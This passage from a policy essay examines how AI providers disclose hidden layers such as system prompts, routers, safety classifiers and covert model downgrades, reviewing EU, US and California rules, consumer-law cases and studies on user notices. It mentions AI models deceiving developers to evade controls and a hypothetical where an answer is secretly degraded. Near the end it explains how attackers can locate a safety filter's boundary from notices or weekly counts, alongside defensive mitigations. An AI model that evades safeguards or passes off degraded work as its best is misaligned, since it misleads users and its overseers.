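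The report goes to the EU's AI Office. Companies publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. So a regulator may have a prompt that developers working with the model have never seen. A single prompt in a report is also a poor record of a system like Grok, because xAI edited Grok's published instructions four times in one week of July 2025.

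### What American agencies can ask for

The US government sets conditions on the language models it buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo also known as M-26-04, requires federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The executive order behind the memo lets sellers disclose a system prompt as one way to be open about such judgements.

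The memo has two levels of disclosure. Every agency must request the seller's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guides for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that needs more may also ask about:

- system-level prompts, particularly those on how to answer when information is incomplete or contradictory
- the types of output that filters restrict
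- classifiers, prompts, fine-tuning and filters added by a seller that didn't develop the model.

Agencies can therefore choose whether to obtain system prompts, although people reading accounts of the memo could easily assume they must always do so. An agency that buys an assistant to summarise security incidents might reasonably never ask for them.

The last item would help with the problem Zhang and colleagues found, where an apparently genuine model performed far worse through unofficial resellers than through Google. Asking about added controls might have revealed the cause if the seller answered honestly.

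Routers do not appear in either list. One optional item covers features that show where an answer came from, which could include a label naming the model, but the example given is citing sources. Vought also suggests that agencies consider requiring new disclosures when a seller adds features or components. The agency could then learn of a new filter, but the disclosure wouldn't help an employee work out whether the filter had affected a particular answer.

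Agencies can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a breach, which gives the requests some force. Purchasing departments have begun to apply them, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance for its own contracts in May. But the memo doesn't cover national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It also gives no rights to members of the public, who may use the same model with the same prompt.

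### California's three laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. In its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic named the Act as one of the laws its compliance framework is designed to meet. The Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. When they release a new model or substantially modify an old one, they must publish a report including the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

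A developer can put all this in a system card, and Anthropic disclosed the hidden limit on Fable 5 in one. If the limit counted as a generally applicable restriction, that passage was probably enough to comply with the Act, which doesn't require a notice when a restriction affects someone's request. The Act requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, but has no equivalent rule for a developer that misleads its users about a control. Its ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it.

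The state's AI Transparency Act comes closer to event disclosure, but it covers only pictures, video and audio, not text such as an answer about drug interactions. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users, and a 2025 amendment moved its start to August 2026. Where technically feasible, each file must carry a hidden marker with the provider's name, the name and version of the system that made it, the time, and a unique identifier. This is a basic version of the signed record described in the previous section. A company might still name the product as the system and leave out the model that a router chose.

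A third law covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a person's social needs. Their operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, publish details of it, and refer users at risk to a crisis service. This is one of the few rules that require a company to disclose how a particular intervention layer works. A user in distress sees the referral, but the company doesn't have to tell them that it has also changed the model. The cleaning shop wouldn't have to do any of this, because the law exempts bots that only provide customer service.

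### When a product isn't what the company described

Consumer protection law may apply to prompts and routers, even though it doesn't mention them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. European law similarly prohibits companies from omitting information that an average consumer needs to make an informed purchase.

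Apple's treatment of ageing iPhones shows that a company can be penalised for degrading a product without telling its users. Software updates in 2017 slowed phones with worn batteries to prevent sudden shutdowns, but Apple didn't tell the owners. In 2020 it agreed to pay a €25 million fine in France for misleading consumers by omission. French authorities noted that many people may have replaced a battery or bought a new phone because they didn't know the cause. Apple's reasonable technical purpose didn't excuse its silence. The slowdown was easier to prove than a weakened AI answer would be, because people could run the same speed test on many phones.

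The FTC's case against the American phone company AT&T concerned how prominent a disclosure must be. The agency alleged that AT&T had sold "unlimited" data plans and then drastically slowed the connections of customers who used a few gigabytes in a month. AT&T settled for $60 million in 2019 and agreed to disclose such restrictions prominently, not in fine print. A regulator could make a comparable argument about Fable 5, because Anthropic left the hidden limit out of its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and described it only in the system card. Anthropic could reply that it had disclosed the limit publicly and that very few customers were affected. European consumer law would offer little help, because most of the affected customers were organisations.

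Model menus may be a clearer case. When someone pays for access to GPT-4o, selects it and gets an answer from another model, the menu has arguably misdescribed the product. OpenAI had announced beforehand in a blog post that it would switch models, but a subscriber who hadn't read the post would have no reason to doubt the menu.

Since 2022, EU countries have also applied a directive that restricts how companies change digital services after a sale. A company may change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. The company must tell the consumer and can't charge extra. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the company must give advance notice, and the consumer can usually leave within 30 days. Retiring a model or adding a permanent filter fits this rule fairly well. A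 router that sends one message to another model and then switches back fits it less well, because the service's design stays the same from day to day. The notice would describe the change once, so consumers would still have to guess when it affected them.

Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, examined Anthropic's launch page for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic had tested the model at maximum reasoning effort, but customers get medium effort unless they change the setting. The page did not give the effort level used to test the older model, Opus 5. On one science test, the published scores were 29.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 58.7 per cent for Opus 5.5, and Maier argues that a difference in settings could explain some of the gap. Maier had no evidence that Anthropic had skewed the comparison and didn't accuse it of doing so. Anthropic did disclose the setting for the new model, which makes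 a claim of deception harder to support, but a customer who relies on the score and keeps the default is using a different configuration from the one tested.

### Prompts that companies publish

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited two of eight companies with publishing the system prompts for their leading products. Anthropic had published the prompts for its web and mobile apps since August 2024 and logged changes to them. xAI had put the prompts for several Grok products on GitHub under a licence that allows reuse. The institute listed the other six companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, as having "No transparency on system prompts for frontier systems".

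That entry is less serious for models that people can download. Someone who runs Llama or DeepSeek R1 on their own computer writes the system prompt and can remove it, but users of those companies' hosted chatbots can't. The indicator also covers only one layer, so a company could score well on it while hiding its router. For the same reason, OpenAI gets no credit on it for publishing its Model Spec.

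The institute cites Willison's finding that Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools. Those prompts also don't apply to Anthropic's API, whereas xAI's collection includes text that xAI adds to API requests. A developer who got an unexpected date from Grok could therefore look for the cause in xAI's files, while developers had to discover GPT-5's hidden date by experiment.

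When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. A developer who uses the same model through the API without those instructions should expect it to behave differently. Publishing the system prompt helps that developer see what is missing, but it doesn't reveal whether Anthropic adds anything to API requests.

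A year later, disclosure practices have changed only partly. Anthropic still publishes its app prompts, while most providers keep theirs confidential. By giving developers refusal codes and revised image prompts, companies have become more open about blocked or rewritten requests than about the instructions that shape ordinary answers.

### Promises about covert changes

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic's later models visibly switched to another model for AI development work. Anthropic noted in the revised Fable 5 card that these safeguards were no longer "different in nature" from its others. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, switches to Opus 5 for some requests about building frontier language models, such as writing low-level code for certain AI chips. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM* that users can turn the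 switching off, and Anthropic then blocks the request. App users of Fable 5 did not have this choice in June. Someone who needs consistent answers may well prefer an open refusal to an answer from a weaker model.

In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic also disclosed that it had temporarily given the cybersecurity safeguards a wider margin against attempts to defeat them while it worked to reduce false alarms. Security researchers can therefore expect some unnecessary interventions, though Anthropic doesn't say how many in its summary.

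In November, Anthropic repeated that it had removed the undisclosed research safeguards from the original Fable 5 in June (Levytam, 2026, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*). Its spokesperson's assurance about silent degradation covered only answers about AI research, not Anthropic's reminders or its stricter filters for repeat violators.

OpenAI has promised not to use ChatGPT's system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. A hidden instruction to favour one political party would break this promise, but a switch to a weaker model wouldn't, because it involves no system message. OpenAI also adds the date to API requests, which doesn't break the promise either.

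Anthropic and OpenAI have stricter honesty rules for their models than for the software around them. Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is holding back, and it shouldn't pass off a deliberately poor answer as its best. Under OpenAI's Spec, a model shouldn't mislead users by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. But a model can apply these rules only to what it knows. In June, Fable 5 could have tried its hardest on a training script while a steering vector made the result worse, and it might honestly have told the user that the script was its best work.

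Claude may keep a developer's instructions confidential, but under the constitution it should not deny that they exist. A customer of the cleaning shop who asks could therefore learn that there is a system prompt without learning its contents. Asking wouldn't reliably reveal a router or an output filter, since neither has to leave any trace in the model's input.

Voluntary promises can have legal consequences. If a company promises a notice for every switch and then switches a user without one, it has misdescribed its product, and a consumer regulator can use the promise as evidence. A company that has promised nothing is harder to challenge, so without a general duty to disclose, the law may put more pressure on companies that have been open than on those that have kept quiet.

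### Where the rules leave gaps

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a social network that removes or demotes a user's post for breaking its rules must generally tell that user, explain why, and state whether it used automated tools. The duty covers users' posts, so it doesn't normally apply to a chatbot's answers. The American aviation law of 2020 doesn't require cockpit notices when automated systems intervene.

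The table compares the rules that deal most directly with AI models. "Not named" means no provision mentions the layer, although a broader duty might still cover it. The table omits Article 13 and consumer law because they don't name particular layers, but either could apply to a layer that made a product much worse than its description.

| Layer | EU code of practice, to the AI Office | M-26-04, to a federal agency | California's frontier Act, to the public | Examples of voluntary disclosure |
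|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's system prompt | Content | Content, if the agency asks | Not named | Content: Anthropic for its apps, xAI more widely |
| Injected reminders | Not named | Possibly content, as a kind of prompt | Not named | Existence: Anthropic |
| Prompt rewriting | Not named | Not named | Not named | Content and event: OpenAI and Google, to developers who use their image tools |
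| Safety classifiers | Topics the model should refuse | Types of output restricted, if the agency asks | General restrictions on use | Event: refusal codes from Anthropic and OpenAI, to developers |
| Routers and fallback | Not named | Not named | Not named | Event: Anthropic's notices, and ChatGPT's labels on some replies |
| Steering or extra weights applied to some requests | Not named | Fine-tuning by a reseller, if the agency asks | Possibly, as a general restriction | Existence: Anthropic in June 2026, for the limit it then withdrew |

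## What should operators be told, and does telling them help?

No general rule entitles users to learn that a filter or router has changed the answer to their request, but pilots have something close to that right. *Flight guidance system*, a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires large aircraft to show pilots which mode the automatic flight system is in, which modes are ready to take over, and when the system changes mode or drops back to another, although MCAS wasn't one of these modes.

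The rule also includes the sentence "Selector switch position is not an acceptable means of indication." A switch shows what the pilot asked for, which may not be what the aircraft is doing. ChatGPT's model menu had the same weakness in September 2025, when it could show GPT-4o while another model wrote the reply. A provider that applied the cockpit rule would label each reply with the name of the model that wrote it.

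### From the cockpit to the chatbot

Cockpit designers make some mode changes more noticeable than others. Under the US rule, pilots must get a warning they can both see and hear when the autopilot disengages, but only a caution when the automatic throttle does. Garmin's manual *Flight Director Modes* describes a system in which a routine mode change appears in reversed colours for ten seconds, while a change caused by lost sensor data flashes amber. AI providers could grade their notices similarly. A log entry is enough when a router moves a request between two identical servers, but a coding agent that drops to a weaker model halfway through a job should pause and ask before it edits more files.

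A notice should also give a reason the operator can act on. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites earlier research that found people considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than ones that gave information or suggested another route. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people rated every kind of refusal below a full answer, but they minded least when the model gave them part of what they wanted. These studies measured people's reactions, not their ability to predict the system, but a useful reason should help with prediction too. For example, a developer can act on "this account needs identity verification" but can't tell from "request failed" what went wrong.

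Providers should also keep a system's behaviour stable between announced versions, because even an improvement can hurt people who have learned where the old version fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), using a game in which online workers judged 150 objects with help from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's verdict earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead choose a guaranteed correct answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as failing on every blue square.

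Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. Workers did better if the update only removed old mistakes, but if it introduced mistakes where Marvin had previously been right, they did worse than workers whose Marvin was never updated.

The payoffs help explain this. In every 100 objects, a worker who knows about the blue squares accepts 80 correct verdicts and earns $3.20. Suppose an update fixes all the blue squares but adds 15 mistakes elsewhere. A worker who hasn't noticed now accepts 65 correct verdicts and 15 wrong ones, and earns 20 cents (65 × 4 − 15 × 16). Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score:

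compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the example, the score is 65/80, or 81 per cent. When the researchers retrained a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital, its overall performance improved but its compatibility score was only 40 per cent. Providers could publish this score with each release, at least for tasks with clear right answers.

People who had built their work around GPT-4o complained of a similar loss when OpenAI removed it in August 2025. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), users described learning its quirks and designing prompts around them, and one called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". OpenAI restored the model and, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to switch. Announcing changes in advance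 in a change log, and keeping both versions available for a period, would give users that time.

Operators also need practice with exceptions. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied 26 people using a system that keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. When the system failed, drivers' reactions depended on their mental model of it, not on how much they trusted it. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to teach people when a system won't work instead of just telling them to be careful. Few chatbot users will take a course, but developers could practice if providers published a harmless test phrase for each kind of intervention that always triggers it.

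### A record for the developer and a notice for the customer

A developer's software has to react to an intervention automatically, and the developer may need to investigate it weeks later. Developers therefore need a machine-readable reason for the intervention, the name and version of the model that answered, and a link to the change log. Users need to know what happened to the reply and what to do next.

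Suppose a classifier flags the cleaning shop customer's question about bleach and ammonia, and a weaker model answers it vaguely. The provider could attach the following record to the response. The models and dates are invented.

| Field | Value | Wrong inference it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | Main 4, version of 2 November | The provider has replaced the version we tested |
| Model that answered | Small 2, version of 15 September | Main 4 is bad at household chemistry |
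| Action | Fallback | This was just an unlucky answer |
| Trigger | The customer's message | Our system prompt set off the filter |
| Reason | Chemical hazards | Detailed questions get worse answers |
| Text received | 8 words, unchanged | Something cut or rewrote the question |
| Duration | This reply only | The assistant will stay weak for the whole conversation |
| Filter version | Changed on 1 December | The app update we released that day broke the assistant |
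| Review code | A number to quote in an appeal | We can't do anything about a false alarm |

Records of which requests were altered would let a developer separate those requests from the rest, instead of seeing only the overall share of poor answers. The developer would then know when rewriting the system prompt was unlikely to help much.

A case from May 2026 shows the value of a field for the input received. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) describes a test of whether OpenAI's audio models would estimate a speaker's age. During the test, OpenAI replaced one model with another. When asked whether the speaker in scripted clips was over 13, the old model refused 94.0 per cent of the time and the new one refused on all 924 attempts. When asked how old the speaker was, the new model replied to 34.5 per cent of requests, but each time it asked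 for the clip the researchers had already sent. They couldn't tell whether it had received any audio. A version field would have alerted a developer to test again, and an input field could have distinguished a refusal from a broken connection.

The shop's customer doesn't need nine fields. The app could show this under the reply:

> A safety check flagged this question, so a simpler model answered it. This applies only to this reply. You can read the product safety sheet or report a mistake.

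The first sentence of the notice gives the customer a better explanation than that the assistant is stupid or their question was badly worded. The second keeps them from giving up on the conversation. The safety sheet probably has the answer they came for, so they can proceed even if nobody reviews the false alarm. The notice doesn't mention chemical weapons because that would sound like an accusation. Some subjects need different wording. For example, someone who has just written about suicide might take "a safety check flagged this" as a rebuke, so a plain label naming the model would be kinder.

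The software that made the switch should produce the notice, because a model can't be relied on to do it. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether models disclose that they are AI when asked. Longer character descriptions in the prompt made them disclose it less often, even when the prompt contained no instruction about such questions.

The notice should also state only facts about the reply. In interviews for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), regular users switched between treating a model as a calculator and as a collaborator, and these contradictory views helped them tolerate its faults. A short notice can't replace both views with one correct mental model, but "a simpler model answered" makes sense under either.

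### Explanations, trust and prediction

A short explanation can restore trust after a disappointment, but too much detail can undo the benefit. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 learners in an online course who graded one another's essays. Software then adjusted the grades to allow for harsh or lenient graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned learners to see only their final grade, the grade with a short account of the adjustment, or both plus the original grades. The table gives their average trust in the grading, on a scale from 0 to 6.

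| What learners saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When the procedure was explained, disappointed learners trusted the system as much as satisfied ones did. Trust was 0.70 points higher among the disappointed learners, but it was also 0.48 points lower among the satisfied ones, which helped close the gap. Each cell of the table averages only about 17 people, so either difference could be partly chance. The explanation also presented the adjustment as a correction for bias, which is reassuring in itself. Higher trust therefore doesn't prove that a notice works, because a reassuring explanation could raise trust in a system that deserves less of it.

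*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) directly measured how well people could predict a model's output. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, but the model used either two features of the apartment or eight, and only some participants could see its formula. In the main experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

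People who could see the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they didn't follow those predictions any more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, even though doing so would have improved their estimates. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

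The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the final experiment, they showed some participants a line of text saying that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

Publishing a system prompt is a little like showing the formula, and an event notice is more like the line about the unusual apartment. On this evidence, content disclosure could help developers predict a system in general but distract them from a request that went wrong, unless the provider also flags that request. The comparison is loose because nobody can calculate a chatbot's reply from its prompt the way anyone can calculate a price from a two-part formula.

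General warnings have a poor record. In two experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* gave participants an assistant whose suggested text favoured one side of an issue. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's position, and warning them about the bias, beforehand or afterwards, didn't reduce the effect.

Specific disclosures worked much better in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, the experiment with a manipulative chatbot and 488 participants. The beliefs of participants who got no disclosures moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective on a 100-point scale. Beliefs moved only 3.3 points among those who saw labels on particular replies explaining the tactic and hidden aim. The timing and detail of the labels may explain why they worked when the writing assistant's warnings failed, but the two studies used different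 tasks and kinds of influence.

The labels were accurate because the researchers had built the chatbot to record its tactic before it wrote each reply. Two people who tried to identify the tactics from the text alone agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's agreement with them was close to chance. An independent warning tool would have the same problem with hidden layers, so reliable event notices will probably have to come from the provider.

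Knowing about a problem doesn't always change what people do. The DISARM labels lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than their intention to follow its advice. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that shows the evidence behind an AI's answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the AI less when they used the tool, but relied on it just as much. This is another reason for a notice to include a next step.

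In the automated driving experiments reported in *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), trust usually fell temporarily after a malfunction, but not among people who had been given more information about the system. This offers some reassurance to providers, who may worry that disclosing interventions will drive users away. However, none of the experiments tested a notice that a router or safety filter had acted.

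### How many notices people will read

People who get too many alarms start to ignore them, which is known as alarm fatigue. Notices that a fallback model answered can also become tiresome, but they have the advantage that, unlike false alarms, they are true even when the classifier was wrong to intervene.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how the frequency of an AI's refusals changes the effect of explaining them. They showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared AI responses, some correct and some false. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the responses were refusals. Some groups saw refusals without a reason, and others saw them with a brief reason, such as that the AI had found conflicting information.

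| Refusals among 18 responses | Satisfaction without a reason (1 to 5) | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The improvement with four refusals was too small to rule out chance. These refusals concerned missing knowledge rather than safety, and the reasons given didn't suggest a next step, so better notices might keep helping for longer. Both rates are high compared with Anthropic's estimate that fallback would affect fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions. But a research chemist might well see a notice on one question in five. For that person, a standing message at the top of the session and a small label on each affected reply would be better than repeating the same paragraph every time.

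Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Satisfaction scores are therefore a bad way to decide whether to disclose, because a provider that judges its product by them has an incentive to weaken an answer without saying so rather than refuse openly.

The interviews that shaped DISARM suggest how to present the details. An early version had an always-visible panel that listed every tactic the chatbot had used. The 12 people who tried it rarely used the panel and found it overwhelming, but they read the small tags under replies and opened them when they wanted more detail. The final version interrupted users once and let them choose whether to view the rest.

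Length is also a problem for published prompts. The nine Anthropic prompts that Neumann and colleagues collected averaged 11,714 characters, or roughly 2,000 words. In their survey of 109 users, 89 per cent wanted at least some disclosure of system prompts, but only 27 per cent wanted the full text, and 23 per cent preferred a summary. Respondents most often wanted to see the disclosure on first use (60 per cent), after an update (55 per cent) or in the settings (55 per cent). Since people may not read everything they ask for, a provider could show a short summary on first use and only the changes after each update, with the full prompt in the settings.

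### Disclosure that gives attackers less

In the same survey, 73 per cent of respondents agreed that publishing prompts creates security risks. Event notices also let attackers search for a filter's boundary, as Anthropic warned, but providers can limit what attackers learn without hiding the intervention.

They can start by naming the category and withholding the score and threshold. If the shop's record included a score of 0.64 and a threshold of 0.6, an attacker could change one word at a time and keep every change that lowered the score. Without the score, most small changes would appear to do nothing. The category reveals little to an attacker, who already knows what they asked about. An honest developer loses almost nothing by not seeing the score. Withholding it slows an attacker but doesn't stop them, since the notice still shows which requests the classifier flagged.

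A provider could slow attackers further by sending each developer a weekly count of altered requests instead of a notice with each one. But an exact count can still reveal where the filter's boundary lies. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from harmless to dangerous, and the filter alters everything past some point. If the weekly report shows 370 altered requests, the attacker knows that the boundary lies between the 630th and 631st versions. If the provider rounded the count to the nearest hundred, the attacker could narrow the boundary only to a range of about 100 versions and would have to wait another week to search within it.

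For an honest developer, a rounded weekly count is much better than nothing. If 30 per cent of an organisation's requests were altered, it would find out within days. But the count wouldn't show which answers were affected, and someone might already have acted on one of them.

A provider could instead show a notice on every request about a sensitive subject, whether or not the classifier fires: "Answers about this subject may come from a weaker model." An attacker would learn nothing about the classifier from this. Everyone who asks about the subject would be unsure which model answered, but people asking about anything else would not. Many of the notices would be unnecessary. If 20,000 in a million requests concern cybersecurity and the classifier flags 1,000 of them, 19 of every 20 notices will appear with an ordinary answer.

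The most sensitive details, such as the exact trigger, could go only to auditors, who could publish how often the filter makes mistakes. That wouldn't help the shop's customer, who would still have a vague answer about bleach and need to know that a different model wrote it.
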